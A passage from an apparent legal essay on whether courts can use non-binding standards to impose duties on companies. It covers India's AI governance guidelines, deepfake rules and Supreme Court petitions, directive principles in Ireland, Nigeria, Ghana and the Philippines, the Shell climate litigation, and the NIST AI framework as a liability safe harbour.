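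The committee said some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures, with sector regulators enforcing them, and the government may publish a schedule for compliance with the accountability measures within nine to twelve months. Until then the committee relies on incentives, such as access to regulatory sandboxes (trials under relaxed rules), official certificates and technical help. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026), a critical review of the policy, argues that official documents speak of privacy, fairness and human oversight while the law gives citizens no explicit right to contest a fully automated decision and sets no binding risk tiers. The review examines documents, not enforcement records, but the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, also acknowledges that current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability".

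### Two petitions on AI

Aarati Sah, an advocate, asked the Supreme Court to order the government to regulate and license AI tools, including those that can imitate real people in images, video and audio. According to The Daily Guardian's *Policing Deepfakes* (2025), Sah wanted mandatory labels on synthetic content, rapid removal of deepfakes made without consent, a national authority to license powerful models, and accountability from companies such as Meta and Google.

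Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi closed the case on 4 December 2025. LiveLaw's *Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content* (2025) reproduces the order. At the start of the hearing, two senior advocates for Meta, which the petition sought to regulate, pointed out that MeitY was consulting on draft rules for AI-generated content, published in October. On that basis, the judges decided that the government was effectively addressing the issues and that there was "no necessity for judicial intervention at this stage". The Daily Guardian reports that the government told the bench about the draft, but the order names Meta's lawyers.

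The draft rules covered labels and takedowns but did not create a licensing system, so they addressed only part of what Sah had asked for. A month earlier, Ravindran's committee had advised regulators to avoid licensing.

The same two judges had been more demanding a week before, though they still left it to the government to write the rules. On 27 November 2025, in cases about harmful online content, they called the industry's self-regulation ineffective and asked the government to draft rules within four weeks, after public consultation, as The Wire's *Free speech at stake as SC pushes for stricter online content rules* reports.

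Narendra Kumar Goswami, who argued his own case, modelled his petition more closely on *Vishaka*. According to *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (Shrivastava, 2026), he asked for an expert committee, including the Court's nominees, to write binding guidelines within three months on how the state uses AI in areas such as welfare, policing, surveillance and content moderation. The guidelines would have the force of law under Articles 141 and 142 until Parliament legislated. They would require impact assessments, bias audits and human oversight of high-risk systems. In the meantime, governments could not deploy new high-risk systems without safeguards such as notice, reasons and human review for the people affected.

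On 13 August 2026 Kant, Bagchi and Justice V. Mohana declined to take up the petition. The Chief Justice explained that the subject was highly technical ("We are not the experts") and a matter of policy. Goswami had already sent his proposals to the government in February, and the judges left the government free to consider them. They expressed no opinion on the merits, so they did not rule out a later case.

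### What the 2026 rules require of companies

In February 2026 the government issued the final version of the draft that ended Sah's petition, as amendments to the Information Technology Rules. The amendments took effect on 20 February, less than three months after the Court's order. They cover audio, images and video that look real but that a computer has created or altered. They do not cover text or routine editing.

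A company that offers a tool for making such content must label the output prominently and embed permanent metadata or another identifier in it, as far as technically feasible. It must also take reasonable technical measures to stop people from using the tool to make unlawful material, such as sexual images of children. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content. Companies must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36.

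Section 79 of the Information Technology Act shields "intermediaries", companies that store or transmit other people's content, from liability for what their users post. An intermediary that breaches these duties can lose this protection and become liable for its users' unlawful content, which is a serious threat to a social media platform with hundreds of millions of users.

The threat of losing immunity under section 79 may be weaker for an AI developer. Ravindran and colleagues point out that the immunity is for companies that do not select or modify the content they transmit, and conclude that it probably does not cover many systems that generate content. If so, a developer has little to lose because it never had the protection, though it could still face ordinary liability for what its model produces. The committee wanted Parliament to amend the Act to specify how it classifies AI systems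 and who is liable for them.

The wording of these rules doesn't come from any of the seven sutras. Labelling fits the sixth, on understandability, and Ravindran and colleagues discuss watermarks. But MeitY published the draft rules in October 2025, before it released the sutras, and deepfakes were already a political concern. The values and the rules came from the same worries at the same ministry, so their similarity is weak evidence that one produced the other.

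### Do the conditions for *Vishaka* hold for AI developers?

Neither petitioner asked for quite what the Court did in 1997.

| | *Vishaka* | Aarati Sah | Goswami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would owe the duties | All employers, public and private | AI companies and platforms | Central and state governments |
| Who would write the rules | The Court, with the government's help | The government | An expert committee that included the Court's nominees |
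| Legal basis of the rules | Judgment, under Article 141 | Statute or regulations | Judgment, under Articles 141 and 142 |
| What the government had already done | Ratified the convention, but passed no law on harassment | Published draft rules | Published voluntary guidelines |

Neither petition asked the Court to write rules for AI developers, so the Court has not refused to do so. Sah wanted duties on companies but did not ask the judges to create them, while Goswami wanted judge-made law only for the state. The reasons the Court gave in the two cases would also apply to a request for judge-made rules on developers.

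One condition, that fundamental rights bind private companies, is probably easier to meet now than in 1997. Bhagwati left that question open, and Verma never discussed it. In *Kaushal Kishor* (2023), four of five judges held that people can enforce their rights under Articles 19 and 21 against private parties. A petitioner could now argue that a developer violates the right to life with dignity when its model produces sexual deepfakes of real women.

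Verma's method works only where no domestic law covers the subject, which is a harder condition to meet. The 2026 rules now cover much of synthetic media, so a court would have little room to add its own. Other risks, such as a biased model that rejects loan applicants, are less regulated, although the government would answer that existing data protection and consumer laws apply. The Court has not always treated a pending law as a reason to hold back. In 2012 it issued new directions on harassment even though one house of Parliament had reportedly passed a bill on the subject. The difference may be that in 2012 the judges were defending the Court's own guidelines, whereas in 2025 they would have had to start from nothing.

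AI also has no equivalent of the women's convention. India has endorsed the G20's 2019 AI principles, which draw on the OECD's, but these are not a treaty. Verma took his definition from a recommendation that was also non-binding, so the lack of a treaty may matter less than it seems, but that recommendation interpreted a treaty India had ratified and described specific conduct. A judge could turn "showing pornography" into a rule for employers with little further thought. To apply "fairness" from a set of AI principles, the judge would have to decide which measure of bias a developer must use and how much bias is too much.

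That is the best case for Kant's remark about expertise, but the remark is not very convincing as a general reason. In 1995 the Court worked through pages of evidence on asbestos fibres and dust levels, then left the technical standard to bodies that could keep it up to date. Goswami proposed an expert committee for a similar purpose. A petitioner could also ask for simpler duties like those in *Vishaka*, such as a complaints procedure and a yearly report, which would not require the Court to take a view on how a model works. Ravindran and colleagues already recommend complaints procedures and transparency reports to companies.

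The government's attitude is probably the most important difference. In 1997 the Solicitor General agreed to the rules, which weakened the charge that the judges were making policy rather than filling a gap. On AI, the government's published policy is to prefer voluntary measures for now, so judges who imposed binding duties on developers would be overruling that policy. Private interests are also better represented now. No lawyer for employers appears in the *Vishaka* judgment, while Meta sent two senior advocates to a hearing on a petition about AI.

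If the Court wrote such rules, it might find them easier to enforce than the harassment guidelines, which applied to every workplace in India. Even state governments lost track of which workplaces complied. Few companies train large AI models, so a court could demand a report from each of them. But many are foreign, and the Court would still need someone with the skills to check their reports.

Courts can also deal with AI one dispute at a time. On 22 December 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered takedowns of alleged deepfake trailers and obscene images of the actor R. Madhavan, relying on his right to control his name, face and voice. The interim order, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Ranganathan Madhavan v. G Filmz Studioz*, also barred unknown persons from using his identity. Such an order binds private parties quickly and needs no new rules. But it protects one person who can afford to sue,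 and it covers only particular content, so it would not require developers to change models that could make similar deepfakes.

*M.C. Mehta* may offer a better way to bind developers than *Vishaka* does, because absolute liability needs neither a gap in the statutes nor the government's consent. Two of Bhagwati's reasons for the rule apply well to AI. Developers profit from the risks of their models, and victims can rarely tell what went wrong inside one. The rule would be much stricter than the graded liability that Ravindran and colleagues recommend, which depends partly on whether a company took due care. Under absolute liability, due care is no defence. A court could ignore the committee's preference because the guidelines do not bind it. However, Bhagwati wrote the 1986 rule for industries that threaten the health and safety of their workers and neighbours. An AI system that caused a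 chemical release might fall within it, but a biased hiring tool almost certainly would not.

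## Ireland, Nigeria, Ghana and the Philippines: what a clause against court enforcement does

India's judges built rights and employer rules on directive principles even though Article 37 bars courts from enforcing them. Other constitutions contain similar goals but give judges different instructions. Ireland wrote the first such list in 1937, and the drafters of Nigeria's 1979 constitution used India's and Pakistan's as models. Ghana adopted its present list in 1992. The Philippines has had a declaration of principles since 1935 and adopted the current one in 1987.

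| Country | Where the goals are | What the text tells the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Article 45 | Parliament alone applies them in making laws, and they "shall not be cognisable by any Court" (no court may deal with them) |
| Nigeria | Chapter II | Under section 6(6)(c), courts may not decide whether a law or act conforms to them, "except as otherwise provided by this Constitution" |
| Ghana | Chapter 6 | They "shall guide" the judiciary, among others, and no clause deals with enforcement |
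| Philippines | Article II | Nothing |

These clauses are a weaker guide to how courts will treat a principle than their wording suggests. An Irish judge used Article 45 against a trade union, Nigeria's Supreme Court relied on a directive to uphold criminal offences that bind private persons, and the Philippine Supreme Court enforced some principles and refused to enforce others.

### Ireland: one case and 66 speeches

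An early draft of the Irish constitution put social goals in the provisions on private property, where courts could enforce them. Civil servants objected that the wording was vague, and the Department of Finance warned that it would "recoil like a boomerang on the Government of some future day". The drafters moved the goals to Article 45 and barred courts from enforcing them. Several concern private business. Under Article 45, the state should prevent free competition from concentrating essential commodities in a few hands, see that banks use credit for the common good, and protect the public from "unjust exploitation" by private enterprise.

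The dispute in *Murtagh Properties v. Cleary* (1972) goes back to 1967, when a pub owner started employing women part-time to serve tables in the lounge and other publicans did the same. The barmen's union threatened to picket the pubs unless they dismissed the women, and the owners went to the High Court. Justice John Kenny held that the threat breached the women's constitutional rights, according to Joyce's *March 7th, 1972*, an Irish Times piece that reprints the court report.

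The constitution did not mention a right to work. But Article 40.3 obliges the state to protect citizens' personal rights and does not list them all, so Irish judges decide which unlisted rights exist. Justice Kenny turned to Article 45, which recognises that men and women equally have a right to an adequate livelihood. He read its ban on court enforcement as covering only the application of the principles in making laws, and nobody in this case was challenging a law. He could therefore treat Article 45 as evidence that the right existed, and he restrained the picket. The union's private status did not protect it, since Irish courts had already held in *Educational Company of Ireland v. Fitzpatrick* (1961) that a picket can infringe other people's constitutional rights, as legalblog.ie's *Freedom of Association* notes.

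The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which bars courts from dealing with the principles "under any of the provisions of this Constitution", presumably including Article 40.3. The Irish judge and scholar Gerard Hogan has called the ruling a "backdoor" for making Article 45 justiciable.

Few judges have used Article 45 in this way since *Murtagh*. *Directive Principles, Political Constitutionalism, and Constitutional Culture* (Kenny and Musgrove McCann, 2022) reports that the case led to no later developments. In *TD v. Minister for Education* (2001), the Supreme Court said it had no power to recognise new economic and social rights. But in *NHV v. Minister for Justice* (2017), a case about an asylum seeker whom the law barred from working, it recognised a right to seek employment without relying on Article 45. According to legalblog.ie's *Economic Rights*, judges may take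 account of the principles when they interpret the constitution, but cannot strike down a law for violating them.

That left parliament to apply the principles, as the drafters intended. Kenny and Musgrove McCann searched the debates of the Dáil, the lower house, from 1937 to the summer of 2021 for speeches that used the principles to argue about policy. They found 66, of which 30 came in the first ten years and only six after 1998. Almost all the early ones came from opposition members, and ministers hardly ever used the principles in reply. In January 1938 a deputy cited the competition principle against a bill that he thought would put beef exports in the hands of a few, and in 2015 another deputy cited it, also about the beef industry. In 1942 three deputies moved that the government give effect to Article 45 by finding work for every adult who could work and wanted to. During the banking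 crisis of 2009 an opposition member used the principle on credit to argue for nationalising troubled banks, but the argument had no effect.

The two scholars admit that a count of speeches misses any influence that nobody mentioned, and they left out the upper house. Still, Irish politicians argue about their constitution constantly, so their silence on this article is some evidence that it has little influence. The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan counts at least 131 Indian statutes that invoke directive principles. Counts of statutes and speeches are not directly comparable, but the difference between the two countries is probably real. The clause against court enforcement cannot explain that difference, because both constitutions have one.

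### Nigeria: a directive as a source of legislative power

Nigeria's 1979 constitution also contained section 6(6)(c), and the Court of Appeal applied it strictly in *Okogie v. Attorney-General of Lagos State* (1981). Lagos State had announced that it would abolish private primary schools. Archbishop Anthony Okogie and other trustees of Catholic schools sued, and the state defended its plan by citing the directive on equal educational opportunity. The judges held that the right to free expression protects running a school, as a way of imparting ideas, and that directive principles must give way to fundamental rights. They added that no court may rule on whether the government has conformed to the directives. India's Supreme Court had taken the same position in *Champakam* thirty years earlier.

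Two decades later, a directive proved much more useful to the government. In 2000 the National Assembly, the federal parliament, passed an Act against corruption. The Act created a commission to investigate and prosecute, and it covers people who offer or pay bribes to public officers as well as officials who take them. Ondo State challenged the Act, arguing that corruption was not among the subjects on which the constitution allows the federal parliament to legislate. In *Attorney General of Ondo State v. Attorney General of the Federation* (2002), the Supreme Court of Nigeria upheld the Act apart from two provisions.

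Their argument started from section 15(5), a directive in Chapter II: "The State shall abolish all corrupt practices and abuse of power." No court can enforce that directive on its own. But Item 60(a) on the list of federal powers allows the National Assembly to set up authorities to "promote and enforce the observance" of the directive principles. Item 68 adds anything incidental to a listed power, and a note in the same schedule counts creating offences as incidental. The National Assembly could therefore set up a commission to enforce the directive and define crimes for it to pursue. Chief Justice Uwais also relied on Item 67, a catch-all, and concluded that the power extends to "persons not in authority under public or government office".

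A criminal defendant, Adebiyi Olafisoye, soon tested that conclusion. Prosecutors accused him and others of giving 3.5 million naira to a member of a judicial inquiry into Nigeria Airways so that the inquiry would favour him and his company. He objected that the Act was invalid. The Supreme Court of Nigeria unanimously rejected the objection in *Federal Republic of Nigeria v. Anache* (2004), although it struck down a subsection on the timing of trials. Justice Tobi wrote that the bar in section 6(6)(c) is "neither total nor sacrosanct", because the words "except as otherwise provided" allow other clauses, such as Item 60(a), to make exceptions.

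One of Olafisoye's lawyers was Professor Ben Nwabueze, who had chaired the sub-committee that worked on the directive principles in 1976. The sub-committee had proposed limited court enforcement. Anyone could ask a court to declare that a law breached the principles. The law would remain valid, but the declaration would be a ground for impeaching the officials responsible. The constitution did not include this proposal. In 2004 Nwabueze's side argued that section 15(5) directs how governments use their existing powers and gives them no new ones.

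That argument has some force, and Tobi's answer went further than the case needed. He wrote that Chapter II "becomes clearly and obviously justiciable" when read with Item 60(a). But it was the Act that bound Olafisoye, and he could not have been tried for breaching section 15(5). Nor could a citizen have sued the government for failing to abolish corruption. The directive settled which parliament could legislate. It did not create the idea that bribery is a crime, because Nigeria's criminal codes already punished corruption, though in only a few sections.

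The result nonetheless held for private persons. In 2017 several members of a Lagos family, two lawyers and a surveyor sued the commission for 600 million naira after it summoned them and froze bank accounts over a dispute about legal fees. A federal judge relied on the *Ondo* ruling and dismissed the claim, according to PRNigeria's *Court Affirms ICPC's Powers* (2017).

No such statute backs the other directives in Chapter II. *The Constitution of the Federal Republic of Nigeria* includes a section on the obligations of the mass media, which is unusual because many media companies are private, but under section 6(6)(c) no court can enforce it directly. Tobi quoted a Nigerian author who complained that legislators had neglected the "breathtaking possibilities" of Item 60. Legislating under such a clause could matter for AI in any federation that has one, since a developer's first defence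 against a national statute may be that the national parliament had no power to pass it.

### Ghana: a ban that the drafters left out

Ghana nearly adopted a ban on court enforcement like India's. The committee of experts that prepared proposals for the 1992 constitution wanted a clause stating that the principles would "not of and by themselves be legally enforceable by any court". The Consultative Assembly, which settled the text, left that clause out. Under Article 34, in the Constitution of Ghana's *The Directive Principles of State Policy* (1992), the principles are to guide all citizens, Parliament, the President, the judiciary, political parties and "other bodies and persons" when they interpret the law or take policy decisions. The President must report to Parliament at least once a year on progress.

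Ghana's judges then disagreed about the effect of omitting the clause. In a 1993 case on official celebrations of the coup of 31 December 1981, Justice Adade wrote for the majority that the whole constitution is justiciable unless it expressly excludes some part. A few years later, in a case about a law on business associations, Justice Bamford-Addo took the experts' view and held that the principles are only guidelines until a court reads them together with an enforceable right or finds that one of them itself creates a right.

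Private lottery companies raised the question again before the Supreme Court of Ghana in *Ghana Lotto Operators Association v. National Lottery Authority* (2008). The National Lotto Act of 2006 reserved lotteries for a state authority, and anyone else who ran one risked a fine or up to three years in prison. The companies relied on Article 36(2)(b), a directive principle that requires the state to foster "a pronounced role of the private sector in the economy". Justice Date-Bah held that courts should presume every principle in Chapter 6 to be justiciable. The government can rebut the presumption by showing that a particular principle does not lend itself to enforcement by a court.

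Date-Bah inferred from the deleted clause that the Assembly had disagreed with its experts, but the history he quoted is less clear. By Adade's account, the 1992 Assembly assumed that directive principles are traditionally not justiciable, and tried only to strengthen their moral force by changing "are for the guidance of" to "shall guide". If that is right, members may have dropped the clause because they thought it unnecessary. Adade had better evidence about the 1979 constitution, when a different assembly voted down an amendment to make the principles non-justiciable.

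The judgment's main argument, though, is that a constitution is a living document and that the times required economic and social rights to be enforced. Date-Bah resolved the ambiguity in Article 34 in favour of enforcement on that ground, which does not depend on what the Assembly meant.

The companies still lost. The judges promised to read the economic principles liberally, so as not to obstruct elected governments, and to strike down only laws "flagrantly at odds" with them. They reasoned that if the state could not reserve lotteries for itself, it could not license banks or insurers either. The presumption therefore gave the companies a hearing against regulation, but no remedy. A justiciable list of values can help a company resist a duty as easily as it can help impose one. If a court ever enforced India's third AI sutra, which puts innovation ahead of restraint, developers could use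 it to resist duties too.

### The Philippines: which clauses need no statute

Philippine lawyers call a provision "self-executing" if a court can apply it without waiting for a statute. Resurreccion (2025) writes that they long dismissed the policies in Article II as not self-executing, a view that goes back to the 1935 constitution. That changed with *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993).

The petitioners were children who sued through their parents to make the environment secretary cancel all existing timber licences and issue no new ones. They said they also represented future generations. They relied on section 16 of Article II, which requires the state to protect and advance the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. The Court held that the right, though it is outside the Bill of Rights, is no less important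 than the rights in it, because it concerns humanity's survival and would exist even if no constitution mentioned it. The Court also held that a timber licence is not a contract, so the constitutional protection of contracts did not apply. It allowed the children to add the licence holders as defendants but did not itself cancel any licences.

Justice Feliciano agreed with the result but worried about the breadth of the right to "a balanced and healthful ecology", which could cover almost anything from air pollution to fishing with dynamite. A defendant needs to know which specific norm it has broken. A judge can easily recognise a vague right, but must then work out what it requires of a logging company.

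Four years later, the Supreme Court of the Philippines set out a general test in *Manila Prince Hotel v. Government Service Insurance System* (1997). A government pension fund was selling 51% of the company that owned the historic Manila Hotel. A Malaysian firm, Renong Berhad, bid 44 pesos a share, and a Filipino company bid 41.58, then offered to match the higher price. Under Article XII of the Constitution, the state "shall give preference to qualified Filipinos" when it grants rights and concessions covering the national economy and patrimony. The fund argued that nobody could rely on this clause without a statute, but Justice Bellosillo disagreed.

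He held that a provision is self-executing if its text fixes the right and the corresponding liability and does not refer the matter to the legislature. Courts should presume that a provision meets this test, because otherwise Congress could nullify the constitution by doing nothing. He found that the preference clause met the test. The paragraph before it would have a weaker claim to being self-executing, since it begins "The Congress shall" and leaves Congress to decide which investments to reserve for citizens. Bellosillo expected that general principles like those in Article II would usually fail the test.

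The Court ordered the pension fund to accept the Filipino company's matching bid, so the duty fell on a state body, although a private company bore the loss. The clause was also less complete than the test implies. It does not define "preference", so the judges had to interpret the word, and they decided that it included a right to match a higher offer after the bidding. The wording would also have allowed a preference that applied only to equal bids.

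Three months later, the same Court reached the opposite result in *Tañada v. Angara*. Senators and other petitioners argued that joining the World Trade Organization violated the commitment in Article II to a self-reliant national economy "effectively controlled by Filipinos". Justice Panganiban, who had dissented in the hotel case, held that the principles in Article II guide judges and legislators but are not ready for enforcement in court. He also rejected the petitioners' reliance on the clause on preference for Filipinos, reading it together with other provisions that favour trade on equal terms and leaving the Senate to balance them.

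The test explains *Tañada* well enough, because no judge could derive a tariff schedule from "self-reliant". It explains *Oposa* poorly, because "healthful ecology" is no more exact a phrase. The best textual difference is that section 16 names a right and the people who hold it, while the economic policy only gives the state a task. The petitioners also wanted different things. Those in *Oposa* asked for a hearing, whereas those in *Tañada* asked the Court to undo a treaty the Senate had approved.

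Later judges have followed both lines of authority. Among the rulings collected by the legal website Lawyerly, one from 2005 declined to apply the hotel case to a different provision, and one from 2007 repeated the presumption and then noted that the Court had already declared some provisions not self-executing. Resurreccion counts at least six state policies that have become self-executing since *Oposa*.

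### Promises for courts or instructions to legislatures?

Scholars disagree about what judges should do with such clauses. In *Reconciling Socioeconomic Rights and Directive Principles with a Fundamental Law of Reason*, Atupare (2014) argues that directive principles in Ghana and Nigeria are promises that people should be able to enforce. He holds that a constitution carries a moral ideal of the common good beyond its explicit text, and that this ideal supports protecting the social and economic rights behind the directives.

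Lael Weis (2017), in *Constitutional directive principles*, sees directive principles mainly as instructions to legislatures. Weis argues that they bind the state but that parliaments should give effect to them, and that drafters chose this design because legislation is often better than litigation at promoting social values. Weis calls such provisions "contrajudicative", meaning not designed for direct enforcement by judges. Khaitan agrees that directives address the political branches first but calls them only "weakly contrajudicative", which leaves room for limited use by courts. He finds two duties in each directive, to work towards the goal now and to reach it at some future date.

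Nigeria fits Weis's account best. Parliament passed a statute to carry out the directive on corruption, and courts then enforced that statute against private people. Ireland fits her description of the design, but the obvious objection to relying on that design is that parliament mostly ignored Article 45 and nobody could make it act. Weis concedes that the means of making directives binding in practice are weak. Atupare's view would give Irish judges a reason to intervene, but it would also require them to override the drafters' clearest instruction to courts.

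*Murtagh* fits Khaitan's account better than Weis's, because the judge used a directive to identify a right and did not enforce the directive itself. Khaitan's second duty is difficult to apply outside India's schooling clause, which set a deadline. Without a deadline, neither a court nor an opposition party can show that the time for "a social order in which justice and charity" prevail has arrived.

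Weis (2018) argues in *Environmental Constitutionalism* that scholars have concentrated too much on environmental rights in court, when most environmental clauses direct legislatures. *Oposa* is the hardest case for her argument. The Philippine judgment partly supports it, since it produced a right to sue but left open what the timber companies owed. But the children went to court because officials were still renewing and honouring the licences, and an instruction to those officials would not have helped the children.

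Ghana presumes that courts can enforce its principles, but its approach is closer to a compromise than that suggests. A court that strikes down only flagrant breaches leaves nearly all the choices to parliament, as Weis wants, while the threat of review gives the government a reason to take the principles seriously. It is unknown whether that threat has any effect, because the court upheld the only law at issue in 2008.

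Kenny and Musgrove McCann doubt that wording can settle the matter. They think directive principles work where politicians already care about the goals, and that text alone cannot create that commitment. Ireland's experience supports them, but it is only one country, and its parliament may have pursued some of the same goals without citing Article 45. Wording also decides little for private companies. Weis and Khaitan both treat the state as owing the duty, so on either theory a company is bound only when another law or right applies to it, such as the Nigerian Act or the right to earn a living that the Irish judge enforced against the barmen's union.

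## Duty of care: how courts use non-binding standards to judge a company

Negligence law already applies to companies, so a court only has to decide what a careful company would have done. Non-binding texts can help it decide.

A person who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, fell short of it, and harmed them by doing so. The standard of care is the level of caution that the duty requires. Under the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the loss from an accident multiplied by the accident's probability. If a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million-dollar accident, the expected loss is $1,000, so a careful company would buy a $200 guard to prevent it.

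Dutch judges use similar factors, which come from a 1965 Supreme Court ruling about a café customer who fell through an open cellar hatch. They ask how likely people are to overlook a danger, how likely and how serious an accident would be, and how much trouble the precautions would cause. Natural Justice's *A Company Is Taken to Court to Enforce Its Commitment* (2022) compares these factors to Hand's formula.

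Judges still need evidence of the risks and of the precautions that careful companies take. Industry practice is one source, but a company can follow it and still be negligent. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for not equipping their tugs with radio receivers, which would have warned the crews of a storm, although few tugs carried them. Official guidelines are another source, even when they are not binding.

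### The 2021 order against Shell

In April 2018 Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, wrote to Royal Dutch Shell that it held the oil company liable for its climate policy. Shell replied that questions about the energy transition did not belong in court. Milieudefensie and other groups then sued, asking for a 45% cut in emissions by 2030 from 2019 levels or, failing that, 35% or 25%. Their claim covered Shell's own emissions (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2) and those of others in its value chain, mostly customers burning its fuel (scope 3), which made up about 85% of the total.

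The claim relied on Book 6, Section 162 of the Dutch Civil Code. Kampourakis (2021) explains in *The Power of Open Norms* that this section makes it unlawful to act against "what is generally accepted according to unwritten law". A judge applying it has to find out what is generally accepted, and a text that most governments and many companies endorse is good evidence of that.

The most important such text in the case was the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing human rights and address harms in which they are involved. The Hague District Court (2021) recorded that Shell's website described its human rights policy as "informed by" the Principles.

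The district court ruled for Milieudefensie in May 2021. It weighed 14 factors, and its main argument had four steps:

1. The rights to life and to private and family life bind states, so the claimants could not invoke them directly against Shell. But the values behind those rights help to determine what care Shell owes.
2. The Guiding Principles create no legal obligations, but they are so widely accepted that they can guide the standard of care, whether or not Shell has endorsed them. They make a company responsible for harm throughout its value chain, including its customers' emissions.
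3. The Paris Agreement does not bind Shell either, but its temperature goals reflect a broad consensus on what would prevent dangerous climate change.
4. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, found that a 45% global cut by 2030 would give a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The judges ordered Shell to reduce the group's emissions by 45%. Shell had to achieve this for its own operations but only make its best efforts for suppliers and customers, and it could choose the means. The fourth step was the weakest because it applied a global figure to one company.

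### The duty without the percentage

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order on 12 November but agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. The appeal judges also relied on the Guiding Principles, as well as the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which are also non-binding. They noted that Shell had endorsed both.

Shell argued that decisions about emissions belong to the legislature, which had passed many climate laws without requiring individual companies to cut emissions by a set percentage. The judges answered that no legislature had declared those laws exhaustive, so a company could comply with all of them and still breach its duty of care. This reasoning lets courts use soft law in more cases than *Vishaka* did, because the *Vishaka* method worked only where domestic law did not address the issue.

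The claim over scope 1 and 2 emissions failed because Shell was not about to breach any duty. Shell had set itself a target equivalent to a 48% cut from 2019 levels, more than Milieudefensie wanted, and had already achieved much of it, so the voluntary target helped its defence.

For scope 3, the judges found that the 45% figure was an average across all sectors and countries. If a factory switches from another company's coal to Shell's gas, Shell's scope 3 emissions rise, but global emissions may fall. Shell sells no coal, and many of its customers are in transport and buildings, where replacing fossil fuels takes longer.

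The judges then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas. The estimates in the case measured slightly different things, and they varied widely:

| Source | Cut in oil by 2030 | Cut in gas by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
| International Energy Agency, 2023 | 28% | 23% |
| UN Environment Programme, 2021, as calculated by Milieudefensie | 36% | 28% |
| EU climate package, according to Shell | 12% | 18% |
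| Experts' figures, as recalculated by Milieudefensie | 28.5% to 51.7% | 30.1% to 50.5% |

The court refused to adopt the agency's figures, even though the agency was not a party's expert, because the agency had never meant its forecast as a legal standard and had changed it within two years. Even the 25% claim failed because other estimates were below 25%, although every figure in Milieudefensie's recalculation was above it.

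The judges had a separate reason to reject the scope 3 claim. About two-thirds of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions come from oil and gas that other companies produce and Shell resells. Shell could have met the target by reselling less, and other traders would probably have supplied the same customers. The judges concluded that Milieudefensie had not shown that ordering Shell to meet the target would reduce global emissions, so the claim might have failed even with an agreed reduction percentage.

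In *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, the international lawyer André Nollkaemper warns against reading the judgment as finding that companies have no obligation to reduce emissions.

### Why the amount was harder to settle

The Guiding Principles apply to all companies, so they clearly cover a large oil producer. They give much less guidance on how much a company must do, because that depends on its size and the severity of the harm, among other things. On the three scales of legal force, the Dutch Civil Code supplied obligation and the courts supplied delegation, but no source supplied precision.

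The Dutch appeal judges, like American judges applying the Sherman Act, had authority to decide what a vague rule required, but they were reluctant to choose a number where experts disagreed. One reason is that Milieudefensie wanted an order about future emissions, which requires a threshold. Someone suing over a past injury only has to show that the defendant failed to take a particular precaution that a careful company would have taken.

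Non-binding texts sometimes also give courts a specific figure. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Dutch state cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Climate negotiators had long discussed a range of 25% to 40% for developed countries as a group, which included the Netherlands, but there was no comparable figure for oil companies.

Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. Its lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeal judges had used a broad standard to decide whether Shell had a duty, but had looked only for scientific consensus when deciding what that duty required. According to Milieudefensie (2026), Cox called the two questions "two sides of the same normative coin". This is a good argument, because judges in negligence cases often decide how much care was enough from conflicting expert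 evidence. But an order to meet a fixed target years ahead is more intrusive than compensation for past harm, which may justify requiring stronger evidence. Cox would also have to overcome the finding about resale.

The Supreme Court had not ruled by early December 2026. Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026), in *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, expect an advisory opinion by the first quarter of 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a decision was likely in early 2027. The judges will consider only whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons.

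Milieudefensie's second case against Shell does not depend on a percentage. In May 2026 it asked an Amsterdam court to stop Shell from producing at oil and gas fields where the company took the final investment decision after 1 January 2022. The appeal judges in the first case had remarked that investing in new fields may conflict with Shell's duty of care. A judge can ban a specific activity without working out Shell's fair share of a global total. Loyens & Loeff, a law firm, sees the case as part of a wider move by climate claimants from abstract outcomes to specific conduct.

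Courts elsewhere may not follow the Dutch courts even on the duty. Roessingh and colleagues report that in May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, ruling on climate cases brought against BMW and Mercedes-Benz, did not accept that it had a role in setting companies' duties to cut emissions.

### The NIST framework as a defence

Two US states have passed laws that give legal weight to a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published the *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It recommends ways for organisations to identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. The state laws give companies that follow the framework a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they meet certain conditions.

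Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using AI systems (deployers) could show reasonable care with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. The framework would therefore have helped define "reasonable care", much as the Guiding Principles did in the Shell case.

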